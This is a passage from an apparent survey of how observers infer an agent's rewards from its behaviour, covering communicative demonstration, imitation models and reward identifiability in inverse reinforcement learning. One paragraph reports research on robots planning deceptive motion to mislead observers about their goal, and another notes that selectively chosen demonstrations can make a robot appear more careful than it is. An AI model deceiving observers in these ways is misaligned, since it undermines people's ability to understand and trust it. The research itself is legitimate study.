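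The problem comes from the explainer's model of the observer. If that model included all three costs, the robot would drive through 58% of the time at α = 1, because driving through would then be the better evidence for a cost of 3. The explainer can also avoid the problem by choosing a grid in which the detour takes two actions, so that going round is optimal.

### Literal and communicative readings

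An observer can read behaviour literally, as the work of an agent that is only doing its task, or as communication from an agent that wants to be understood. Either reading can be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the possible combinations with a person as the demonstrator and a robot as the observer. ("Pedagogic" is their word for communicative.)

In their example, the robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and wants to find out about the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal walker uses either surface equally often, while a communicative walker always uses the grass to make the point. If it is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement:

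| Walker | Robot's reading | Robot's belief that grass is allowed | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Communicative | Communicative | 0 | 0 |
| Communicative | Literal | 1/3 | 0 |
| Literal | Communicative | 0 | 1/3 |

If a person walks in a way meant to show their goal, a robot that assumes they are walking normally will be too cautious in inferring that goal. If the person is walking normally but the robot assumes they are trying to show their goal, it becomes certain of a conclusion that may be wrong.

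Milli and Dragan prove a general ranking for any task in which both sides share the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the observer's inference. Write U(demonstrator, observer) for this payoff, with C for communicative and L for literal:

U(C, C) ≥ U(C, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, C)

The first and last inequalities hold because each observer responds as well as possible to the kind of demonstrator they assume. The middle one holds because, by definition, a communicative demonstrator does at least as well with a literal observer as a literal demonstrator would.

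An observer who reads behaviour literally therefore has the better worst case. The ranking doesn't show that literal reading is better on average, since an observer might gain more by correctly recognising communication than it would lose by wrongly assuming it.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, a robot that read the Do group's routes as communicative did significantly worse than one that read the Show group's routes literally. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the communicative robot with the Show group, whose members were trying to teach. This difference was not significant, although the communicative robot had done better with simulated demonstrators who followed the model exactly.

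Part of the explanation is that the communicative model fitted only 70% of the Show group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the communicative robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%. That was still better than the literal robot's accuracy, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Giving the robot a model that predicted the Show group's behaviour much better didn't help. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals. In their example, two goals each lead to the same ambiguous action a third of the time, so under an accurate model the action is no evidence for either goal. The second goal is twice as common in the data, but the observer assumes both are equally likely. A model that wrongly links the action to the second goal therefore leads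 to the right goal more often. If the observer used the correct prior, the accurate model would be better for inference too.

### When a person is the observer

The proof holds whichever side is human, but the practical advice changes. Milli and Dragan were choosing how a robot should interpret people, and literal interpretation was safer. An explainer is choosing how an agent should behave in front of people, and by the same ranking, a communicative agent does at least as well as one that acts normally, with either kind of observer.

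This holds only if the agent's signals improve a literal observer's inference, and the four-action detour made it worse. The explainer's observer model has to predict correctly whether they do, and Milli and Dragan's results give reason for caution. The communicative model came from cognitive science and its parameters were matched to the same people's behaviour, yet it was still unreliable for inference.

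The model also has to stay up to date. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, simulated teachers who convey a reward function by stating which of two trajectories is better. A teacher who knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner who chose its own questions. Four teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons lost part of this advantage, but the learner could restore some of it by telling the teacher what it had already learned. When 101 people alternated with a simulated teacher, the learner's final estimate was best when the learner chose statements to correct the person's false beliefs about it.

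How people read a robot's behaviour may also depend on whether they think it is trying to communicate with them. *Communication in Action* describes observers who must infer both what a demonstrator wants and whether the demonstrator is trying to communicate. An explainer can reduce this uncertainty by saying which trajectories are demonstrations, but observers may still draw the wrong conclusion, as the mud example shows.

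### The cost of exaggeration, and false goals

A showing robot may also do its job less well. The four-action detour costs the delivery robot 1 point each time, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that legible paths can take a robot closer to an obstacle than people expect. In the version of the showing model that Milli and Dragan used, the demonstrator therefore maximises

task reward + κ × (increase in the learner's belief in the true reward function)

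where κ sets how much teaching is worth. At κ = 0 the demonstrator only does the task. A training session beforehand, with no real parcels to deliver, can justify a higher value than a working day can.

An agent can also use the same mathematics to convey a false goal. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) used the same observer model to plan movements that minimise the probability an observer would assign to the true destination. With two bottles on the table, the robot exaggerates its movement towards the wrong one and turns away late. Six people asked to design deceptive movements exaggerated towards a false destination in 67% of cases. The planned movements fooled viewers significantly more often than ordinary ones did. The most effective strategy for a single encounter stopped working when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly. The deception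 improved some impressions of the robot but could damage trust, especially if people thought it was intentional. Some viewers did not believe that a robot could deceive them on purpose.

Requiring the agent to act optimally limits this kind of deception but doesn't prevent it, because the explainer can still choose which examples of the agent's behaviour to show. A company that wanted its delivery robot to seem careful could show only routes where it makes a two-action detour around mud, and none where it drives through. Every route would be genuine, but the observer couldn't infer an upper limit on the mud cost.

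## How people generalise from the behaviour they see

Someone who has seen the delivery robot go round mud several times, and never drive through it, will probably expect it to go round again, whether they have inferred a high penalty for mud or just think the robot repeats itself. Nearly all the methods so far assume that people infer rewards. If people don't, they may learn little from examples that would be very informative to someone who did.

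### Working backwards from movement to goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed volunteers at MIT animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species.

In the first experiment, the maze had three marked destinations, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each one. In the second, people saw a longer path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In the third, they watched a dot travel to one destination from several starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

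Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with a model that they call inverse planning:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) · P(goal)

The likelihood P(path | goal) comes from a Boltzmann-rational agent that loses reward with every step until it reaches its goal. This is inverse reinforcement learning with a list of possible goals in place of a list of reward weights. In one version of the model, the dot has a fixed destination; in another, it can change its mind; and in a third, it may want to stop somewhere on the way. The researchers also tested a simple heuristic that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and people's average ratings.

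| Experiment | People | Fixed destination | Changing destination | Stop on the way | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Route from a new start | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The heuristic does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because something that moves towards a place is usually going there. Their predictions differ when the dot goes round a wall that has a gap in it. A dot heading for B would have saved time by going through the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest move fitted both equally well. Under the heuristic, A and B are about equally likely. People considered a route the dot could have used but didn't, which is also how an observer learns about mud from the delivery robot's detours.

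The third experiment is closest to the explainer's problem because people had to predict what the dot would do in a new situation. When the dot had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through a certain point, people expected it to go there again. If it had gone there only because a wall blocked the direct route, they expected it to go straight to its destination from its new starting point. Someone who expected the dot to repeat its past behaviour would have predicted a visit to the point in both cases.

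These results are good evidence that people can infer goals from behaviour, but the conditions were favourable. People knew that the dots were intelligent, and the goals were places, so nobody had to work out how many extra steps a dot would take to avoid something. The researchers also gave the models the penalty for each step, because they assumed people take it for granted that the dots prefer short routes. No single version of the model fitted all three experiments, and a close fit to average ratings doesn't show that each person reasoned this way.

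How an explainer introduces the agent may also matter. Before the second experiment, the researchers told people that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The best-fitting model then treated the dots as much less reliable, with β = 0.5 instead of 2. But people may also have found it harder to judge an earlier goal, which could have produced the same change.

### Copying what the agent did in similar cases

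Lage and colleagues instead propose that people predict an agent's action by recalling what it did in similar situations. They took the idea partly from Medin and Schaffer's 1978 exemplar theory, in which people classify a new object by comparing it with objects they remember. They also cite evidence that people sometimes choose their own actions from past experience, without calculating the consequences.

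Their imitation model gives each possible action a score f(s) in every state s. The score is 1 in states where the observer has seen the agent take that action, and 0 in states where they have seen it do something else. In all other states it is a weighted average:

f(s) = Σ v(s, s′) f(s′) / Σ v(s, s′)

Both sums run over all other states s′, and v(s, s′) measures how similar s and s′ are. The observer predicts the action with the highest score. The calculation does not use a reward or a goal.

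Suppose an observer has seen the delivery robot take two extra actions to go round one mud tile, but drive through one tile when the detour took four extra actions. The observer must now predict what it will do when the direct route has three mud tiles and the detour takes eight extra actions. If we describe each grid by its number of tiles and extra actions, and let v fall exponentially with the distance between these descriptions, going round scores only 0.14. An imitator wrongly predicts that the robot will drive through, because the new grid is more like the one where it did so before. An observer who infers rewards knows that the penalty for a tile is between two and four actions. If they consider all values in that range equally likely, they give the correct answer, going round, a probability of two thirds.

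Lage and colleagues compared the two accounts in three simulated tasks: a grid of coloured tiles, a small version of the game Pac-Man, and the HIV treatment. For each task, they produced summaries, short selections of what the agent did in various states. They used SCOT to choose summaries for a learner that infers rewards. For a learner that imitates, they repeatedly added whichever example left it with the fewest wrong predictions about the agent's actions in other states.

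The learner that inferred rewards predicted the agent's actions more accurately on the coloured grid, while the imitator was more accurate in Pac-Man and the HIV task. Each learner generally did best with a summary chosen for its own way of learning. The clearest exception was in Pac-Man, where the learner that inferred rewards did about equally well with either summary.

The researchers then tested 147 people on either the coloured grid or the HIV task with its medical names disguised. Each person saw one of the two summaries, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and described how they had decided. The table gives the proportion of correct predictions by people and by simulated learners in the same states.

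| Task | Summary chosen for | Simulated imitator | Simulated reward inference | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Reward inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | Reward inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described some kind of imitation, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described reasoning about rewards. People who saw the summary chosen for imitators got about four of the nine predictions right instead of three (p < 0.001), while guessing would have given about two.

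The benefit may be smaller across the whole HIV task, because the nine test states exaggerated how much the choice of summary matters to an imitator. The right summary raised the simulated imitator's accuracy from 0.33 to 0.67 in those states, but only from 0.76 to 0.89 across all unseen states. The researchers also used only one summary of each kind per task, so the result may partly reflect those particular examples.

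On the grid, 27% of people described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation, while the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. But which summary people saw made no significant difference to their accuracy, even among the 20 who described inferring rewards. The simulated learner that inferred rewards got every prediction right with one summary and only 22% with the other. If those 20 people had inferred rewards the way it did, their accuracy should have differed greatly between the two summaries, even in so small a group.

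Their descriptions suggest one reason. Someone who decided that the agent was always trying to reach a blue square had inferred a goal, but not the values of all five colours. Although the instructions said that only colour mattered, other people thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, a mistake that an algorithm working with the correct features cannot make.

The two tasks differed in too many ways to show why people imitated more in one than in the other. Lage and colleagues suggest that unfamiliarity played a part, besides the drugs' unpredictable effects. The display may also have mattered. Grid participants saw the whole environment, while HIV participants saw separate bar charts, which are easy to compare but show little about what a treatment will lead to.

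### What people's explanations can show

Narayan collected much more detailed descriptions of people's reasoning. The study reused the lessons from Lee and colleagues' 2024 experiment. One group of participants only predicted the agent's route in each practice test. A second group also explained their predictions, and a third group explained and corrected a wrong route before giving their own. All 39 participants took a final test immediately afterwards, and 30 returned for another about a day later.

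Neither addition had a significant effect on the number of correct answers, either immediately (p = 0.53) or later (p = 0.87). The thesis's abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest better retention. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got worse, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.59). Narayan estimates that detecting effects like those in earlier studies would take at least 20 people per group, but the groups had only 12 to 14.

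The explanations themselves are more informative. Two people sorted 363 of them by type, and Narayan classified each of the 25 participants who had given explanations by the type they used most often:

| Main type of explanation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Costs and rewards of features | 15 |
| The task or its instructions | 4 |
| Their own confidence or confusion | 3 |
| Earlier examples | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

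The 15 people who mostly discussed costs and rewards did better than most of the others. This doesn't show that their way of reasoning caused the higher scores, because Narayan did not assign people to reason in different ways. The explanations may instead be a result of understanding the agent, however people came to understand it. Someone who has worked out the trade-off between mud and distance can use it to explain a prediction, while someone who hasn't is more likely to restate the task or write that they are confused.

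The comparison between reward inference and imitation includes only two imitators, and Narayan reports no significance test for it. A stronger experiment would randomly assign people either to work out what each feature is worth or to look for the most similar example. If the first group predicted new routes better, differences in ability or attention would be an unlikely explanation.

Reasoning about rewards seems to be common in such tasks. It was the main approach of 60% of the people who gave explanations in Narayan's study, and of 65% of Lage and colleagues' grid participants whose descriptions were clear enough to classify. But both studies relied on what people wrote, and people can justify a prediction with reasoning they didn't use to make it.

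### Beliefs about knowledge and learning

Observers also form beliefs that neither account includes. In the interviews for *Can You See How I Learn?*, nine people watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, and said what they thought was happening. The researchers counted 23 inferences about the agent's goals, 36 about what it knew, 50 about how it made decisions, and 18 about how it learned. One observer thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function contained nothing about safety.

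The later study with 34 people replaced this agent with a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed medication across a table. Participants saw three videos of each, from early, middle and late in its learning. They often said a robot lacked knowledge in the early videos, but hardly ever in the last ones. The study can't show how often people would mention knowledge unprompted, because participants answered separate questions about goals, knowledge, decisions and learning after every video. They had also been told what earned each robot a reward, which left less to infer about goals.

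An observer's beliefs about what an agent knows can change what they learn about its rewards. Suppose an observer thinks that the delivery robot's penalty for mud is equally likely to be 1 or 3 points, and the robot drives through mud when a two-action detour is available. If the observer is sure that the robot saw the mud, and assumes that it acts optimally, they conclude that the penalty is 1. If they think there is a 20% chance that it missed the mud, they still see a 17% chance that the penalty is 3. They also become more confident that it missed the mud, raising that probability from 20% to 33%. An explainer who leaves this possibility out of the observer model will overestimate how much the observer has learned about the penalty.

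### What a wrong observer model costs

Huang and colleagues used simulated observers to study what happens when an explainer relies on the wrong model of how an observer learns. They chose examples of the car's driving for each of their observer models, then showed every set of examples to every type of observer. As expected, no set taught an observer better than the one chosen for it. The sets chosen for observers who compare trajectories by Euclidean distance also worked fairly well for the others, so this model is a reasonable choice for an explainer who is unsure how people learn.

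The approximate observers learned very little from the set of random situations. Yet people who saw those situations did not do significantly worse than people who saw examples chosen with the best approximate model without added coverage of strategies. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, or people may be able to make predictions in ways that the simulated observers cannot, for instance by using what they already know about driving.

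In a later analysis, Huang tested observers who learned in the assumed way but ignored one of the car's five reward features, either acceleration or turning. They learned much less, because in half of the chosen situations the car's route was not the best one under the features they considered. In 21% of the situations, even the type of manoeuvre seemed wrong to observers who ignored acceleration. Exact observers did worst, because a single such example makes them permanently rule out the correct trade-off between the remaining features.

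People watching a car on a screen may well ignore its acceleration, because they cannot feel it brake. Huang points out that the simulated observers who ignored acceleration learned best from the same examples that had worked best for people. This fits the idea that people overlooked acceleration, but the match could have other explanations.

Considering too many features did no harm in Huang's simulations, but the test was lenient. Observers passed if they had the right trade-offs between the car's real features, whatever they believed about the extra one. An observer who wrongly thought the car's goals included avoiding turns could pass and still fail to predict when it would change lanes.

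Overestimating how much evidence people need is safer than underestimating it. When Huang doubled the threshold τ or halved λ, the observers changed their minds less readily and learned almost nothing from any set of examples. Observers who changed their minds more readily than assumed still learned well from the examples chosen for approximate observers. Even so, ten examples may not be enough for a very cautious observer. Huang and colleagues had originally chosen both parameters from powers of ten, so their search could not have ruled out a twofold error.

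### Combining rewards with remembered examples

In their 2019 journal article, Huang and colleagues proposed a stronger model of how people learn. As Huang's dissertation describes it, the observer predicts a trajectory only if two kinds of reasoning both support it:

P(ξ | examples) ∝ min( average of P(ξ | w) over the observer's beliefs, Σᵢ g(E, Eᵢ) h(ξ, ξᵢ) )

The average is the prediction of an observer who infers rewards. The sum compares the new environment E and the trajectory ξ with each example the observer has seen. The factor g is 1 if the two environments belong to the same class, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. The factor h is 0 if the two trajectories use different strategies, and otherwise depends on the Euclidean distance between them.

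This explains why it helped people to see every strategy. Suppose an observer has watched the car merge in front of another vehicle but never behind one. The sum is 0 for every trajectory that merges behind, so the observer never predicts that the car will merge behind, whatever they have inferred about the rewards. If they have seen no merges, the sum is 0 for both strategies and they have to guess. They will be right more often than someone who has seen only the wrong strategy, as Huang and colleagues found with real participants.

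Huang compared the models with the confidence ratings from the driving experiments. Models based only on rewards correlated with the ratings at 0.34 to 0.40, and the model based only on similar examples correlated at 0.40. Models that combined the two ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, so the best was clearly better than either kind of reasoning alone, but the worst was no better than relying on similar examples.

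The comparison is somewhat biased towards the combined model, because Huang developed it to explain a pattern in these experiments and then tested it on the same data. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the ratings. Huang also did not use the combined model to choose examples for new participants, so although it describes people's answers better, it may not teach them better.

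### When people are likely to infer rewards

Reward inference is a plausible model when people can easily imagine what else the agent might have done and how much effort it would have taken. Movement through a maze or small grid meets this condition, especially if people know which features matter and believe the agent is competent. Even then, they may infer a rough goal, such as reaching blue squares, instead of a weight for every feature.

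The model is much less plausible when people can't predict the effects of an action, as in the HIV task. It is also incomplete when the agent is visibly still learning, because people can then explain a strange choice by what the agent doesn't know. And if people have seen only one of the agent's strategies, they may keep expecting it even when another would earn more reward.

An explainer can check how a particular person reasons by testing them on a case where the two accounts predict different answers. After the two single-tile demonstrations, the grid with three mud tiles and an eight-action detour is such a case. One answer is weak evidence, since an observer who has inferred a penalty of just over two actions would make the same wrong prediction as an imitator. If several such answers suggest imitation, the explainer should show the person grids like those they will see at work, including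 some with several mud tiles, instead of only the few that best narrow down the penalty.

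## Different goals that produce the same behaviour

Even an observer who inferred rewards flawlessly and watched an agent for years might not learn its reward function. For example, they could never tell a robot with penalties of 10 and 30 from one with penalties of 1 and 3, because both behave the same way. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data.

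Two reward functions are indistinguishable if they lead to the same policy under the behavioural model. An observer with unlimited data knows the agent's policy exactly and can rule out every reward function that would have led to a different one, but the behaviour gives them no grounds for choosing among the rest. (For an optimal agent, the rest are the behaviour equivalence class of the full policy.)

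Having seen too few examples is a separate problem, and more examples solve it. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the observer knows the reward features and that the agent follows an entropy model. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many demonstrations cut the error itself to about a third. They measure error by how much a wrong weight changes the agent's behaviour, so a mistake that doesn't change behaviour counts as no error, and more demonstrations won't correct it.

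Such a mistake may not matter. If all the remaining reward functions lead to the same prediction, the observer can use any of them.

### Changing the reward without changing the behaviour

The crudest alternative explanation is the all-zero reward function, which makes any behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that giving every action the same reward also has this effect.

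Another is positive scaling, R₂ = cR₁ with c > 0, as in the robot with costs of 10 and 30.

Potential shaping moves reward from one time to another. It uses a function Φ that gives each state a number, and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

(Φ is the usual letter here and has no connection with the feature totals Φ(ξ).) Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added at each step cancels the Φ(s) subtracted at the next one, after discounting. Only the very first term is left:

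G₂(ξ) = G₁(ξ) − Φ(s₀)

Every trajectory from the same starting state loses the same amount of total reward, so their ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of change never affects which policies are optimal.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 while the delivery robot is carrying a package and 0 otherwise. The new reward function adds 9 points for picking up a package, subtracts 1 point for each step spent carrying it, and subtracts 10 points for dropping it off. After discounting, the deductions cancel the bonus exactly, however long the trip, so the robot behaves as it did before. But someone who read the new reward function might conclude that the robot values collecting packages for its own sake and dislikes carrying them.

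Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere. This is harmless only if the task never ends. A robot that earned 2 extra points per action until it made its delivery would have a reason never to deliver.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Two reward functions differ in this way if, for every state and action, they have the same average over next states:

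E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)]

Suppose the robot can either put its package in a sorting machine, which sends it to depot x or depot y with equal chance, or leave it at the front desk. Its job ends in every case. One reward function gives 1 point for either depot, and another gives 2 points for x and nothing for y, so using the machine earns 1 point on average under both. Both give 0.5 points for the front desk. An optimal robot uses the machine under both reward functions. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 uses it 62% of the time under both.

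An engineer then alters the machine so that it always sends packages to y. Under the first reward function, using the machine is still worth 1 point, and the robot behaves as before. Under the second, using it is worth nothing, so an optimal robot switches to the front desk, and the Boltzmann-rational robot uses the machine only 38% of the time. Someone who had watched the robot use the old machine for years would have no evidence about which to expect.

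Redistribution can also change the reward for outcomes that never occur. If the robot's wheels never slip, its behaviour doesn't show what it would lose by slipping into the mud.

The broadest class consists of all changes that keep the same actions optimal. Skalse and Abate describe it by choosing a new value ψ(s) for each state, which can be any number, and then setting the rewards so that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

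with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Raising the robot's mud cost from 3 actions to 3.5 is a change of this kind if it only ever faces the four delivery grids from the section on choosing situations, because it would make the same choice in all four. An extreme version pays 1 point whenever the agent takes its usual action and nothing otherwise. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but an observer who adopted it would know no more about a new situation than an imitator does.

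### What each behavioural model reveals

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the agent chooses its actions. The table combines results that Skalse and Abate prove for the three standard models.

| Change to the reward function | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational agent | Maximum causal entropy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing it with zero | Possible if the agent can break ties in any way | Ruled out | Ruled out |
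| Positive scaling | Possible | Ruled out if β is known | Ruled out if α is known |
| Potential shaping | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Redistribution over next states | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |

(The first row assumes that the agent isn't in fact choosing at random.)

Noisy agents reveal more because their mistakes carry information. An optimal agent shows only which action is best, while the frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational agent's actions also show by how much:

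log [P(a | s) / P(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

With β = 1, a robot whose mud cost is 3 takes the two-action detour 73% of the time, and one whose mud cost is 3.5 takes it 82%. An observer could distinguish them, but only after far more than ten viewings.

An observer who knows β can also infer the scale of the rewards from the frequencies. Without β they can't, because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. A careless robot with a lot at stake can therefore behave exactly like a careful one with little at stake.

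Skalse and Abate show that in any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, behaviour must be somewhat sensitive to the reward's scale. If scaling made no difference, one could shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the behaviour, so by continuity the behaviour would match that of an agent with no rewards. Every reward function would then produce the same behaviour, and an observer could learn nothing about the reward from behaviour. This argument doesn't apply to the optimal agent because its behaviour changes abruptly. It always takes the detour when the mud cost is above 2 and never does when the cost is below 2.

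However much data there is, the frequencies reveal only differences between actions in the same state. Cao and colleagues count what is missing. With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per state. For the maximum causal entropy agent, they show that the reward functions that fit a policy π are exactly

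R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. Whatever v one chooses, it turns out to be the agent's value function under the resulting reward.

A program that returns a single reward function must therefore use a particular v, whether or not its users realise this. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues extend the formula to continuous states and choose v by least squares. They say this picks one standard representative and doesn't remove the ambiguity. Kang covers an older solution from econometrics, which Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. It assumes that the reward for one action is already known in every state, which supplies the one missing equation per state. The result is only as reliable as this assumption, which behaviour cannot confirm.

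### When the environment changes

All this ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent stays in the environment where the observer watched it. Skalse and Abate prove that every reward function consistent with an optimal agent's full behaviour has the same optimal policies there. They assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least sometimes, so that the observer can see which actions are equally good. For the two noisy models, they prove that the remaining reward functions also rank all policies in the same order, including bad ones. An optimal agent's behaviour usually doesn't determine that order. Someone who knows which route the robot prefers may still not know which of two inferior routes it would take if the best one were closed.

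The guarantee fails if the transition function differs at all from the one the observer saw, because reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can then have different optimal policies. Skalse and Abate measure this disagreement on a scale from 0, for reward functions that rank all policies identically, to 1, for those that rank them in reverse. Whatever behaviour the observer saw, some pairs of reward functions that fit it have a disagreement arbitrarily close to 1.

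Their example is a grid with slippery ground, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function might give 1 point for any move that ends further right and subtract 1 for any that ends further left. Another might subtract 1 point for moving straight right and give 2 for either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, trying to move right earns 1 point on average under both. On firm ground, where the agent goes where it intends, it would move right under the first reward function and left under the second.

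The same thing happens if the agent's discount factor changes, this time because of potential shaping. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly for 1 point, or through B for 0 points on the first step and 2 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the longer route is worth 1.8. Shaping can change its two rewards to −9 and 12, leaving its value at 1.8. If the designer then retrains the agent with γ = 0.8, the longer route is worth 1.6 under the original rewards, so the agent still takes it. Under the reshaped rewards it is worth only 0.6, so the agent takes the direct route.

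A tiny change can do a lot of damage when the rewards are large. Suppose the sorting machine starts sending 49% of packages to x instead of 50%. This makes no difference under either of the earlier reward functions. But under one that gives 31 points for x and takes away 29 for y, the average reward falls from 1 point to 0.4, which is less than the robot gets at the front desk. Few observers would find such large rewards plausible. If they are sure that the reward for each depot is between -5 and 5 points, the average can change by at most 0.08, and the robot will keep using the machine.

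The theorem is about what behaviour alone can guarantee, and it doesn't show that inferred rewards usually fail in new environments. Reasonable prior beliefs protect an observer against small changes, but much less against large ones. For example, when the machine sends everything to y, rewards of 2 and 0 are enough to cause the wrong prediction, and it is plausible that a robot is supposed to deliver to x.

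This ambiguity matters for explaining goals because the observer usually wants to predict behaviour in new situations. Economists face the same difficulty in predicting responses to a new policy. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of car taxes in Denmark, which have long been among the highest in the world. The taxes had varied little, so past data offered little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Researchers instead estimated what Danish consumers want from a car and calculated how they would behave under other tax rates. If two sets of preferences explained the existing purchases equally well but implied different responses to a tax cut, the purchase data could not have shown which prediction was right.

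### A short list of known features

Limiting the rewards the observer considers reduces the ambiguity. If they know that only mud, actions and deliveries affect the reward, they won't suspect the robot of disliking one particular corner of the grid.

The formula of Cao and colleagues shows when this works for a maximum causal entropy agent. Two lists of weights w and w′ produce the same behaviour if and only if, for some function v,

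(w − w′)·φ(s, a) = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

for every state and action. With arbitrary rewards there is always such a difference, but a short list of features may not be able to express one. The weights are then fully identifiable.

Even a short list can leave ambiguity if two features always occur together. Suppose the observer knows that the robot loses 3 points either for driving into a mud tile or for driving out of one, but not which. Any route that crosses the tile involves both, so both explanations fit (ignoring discounting). They lead to different predictions if the robot can finish its job at a drop-off point on a mud tile or at a dry one two actions further away. A robot that loses points for entering mud goes to the dry one, because it loses fewer than 3 points for the two extra actions, while a robot that loses points for leaving mud finishes on the mud tile, because it avoids the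 penalty by staying there.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) tested whether knowing the reward's features helps to identify it. They simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates, and observed its optimal behaviour under two levels of fluctuation. These observations did not determine the reward if it could be any function of the state and action. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the three weights exactly.

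Even when the features are known, an optimal agent's behaviour is consistent with a range of weights, which observing it in new grids can narrow. If the direct route crosses ten mud tiles, the robot will take a detour of 28 extra actions but not one of 32, so the penalty for each tile is between 2.8 and 3.2 times the penalty for an action.

An observer who doesn't know the features can prefer simple explanations. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for rewards that vary over time. It assumes sparsity and low rank, which roughly mean that the reward changes rarely or depends on only a few underlying features. In several grid environments, the resulting reward functions transferred better than those from existing methods. Preferring simplicity helps when the true reward is simple in the assumed way. In the sorting example, a reward of 1 point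 for either depot looks simpler than a reward of 2 for one of them, but an observer who preferred it for that reason would be wrong about a robot that is supposed to deliver to x.

### Watching the agent in several environments

A second environment can rule out explanations that the first one left open. In the first environment, an error in the inferred reward goes unnoticed if it has the form v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)], where the average uses that environment's transition probabilities. In the second it must have the form v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]. To go unnoticed in both, it must have both forms at once:

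v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)] = v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)] for every state and action

Constant functions always satisfy this equation. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if at least one of v₁ and v₂ is constant in every solution. They prove that an observer can identify a reward function up to an added constant by watching maximum causal entropy agents with that reward function in two such environments. The environments can differ in transition probabilities, discount factors or both.

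The condition is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. For each action a, let T₁ᵃ and T₂ᵃ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. The calculation uses a matrix with one block of rows per action, in which I − γ₁T₁ᵃ and I − γ₂T₂ᵃ sit side by side. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of independent columns) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank is one less than the number of columns, 2n, because the constant can't be identified.

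They found that the condition held in all 100 of their randomly generated cases, each with 18 states and five actions. It also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid, where the agent's moves went astray at random with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, and when the two versions differed only in the discount factor.

This is compatible with the result that transfer cannot be guaranteed, because the two sets of results rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate consider behaviour from a single environment and let the reward depend on the next state. Cao and Rolland and their colleagues let it depend only on the current state and action. This rules out redistribution, because using the sorting machine must then earn the same reward wherever the package ends up. If the robot really earns 2 points for x and nothing for y, no reward function of this kind fits its behaviour with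 both machines.

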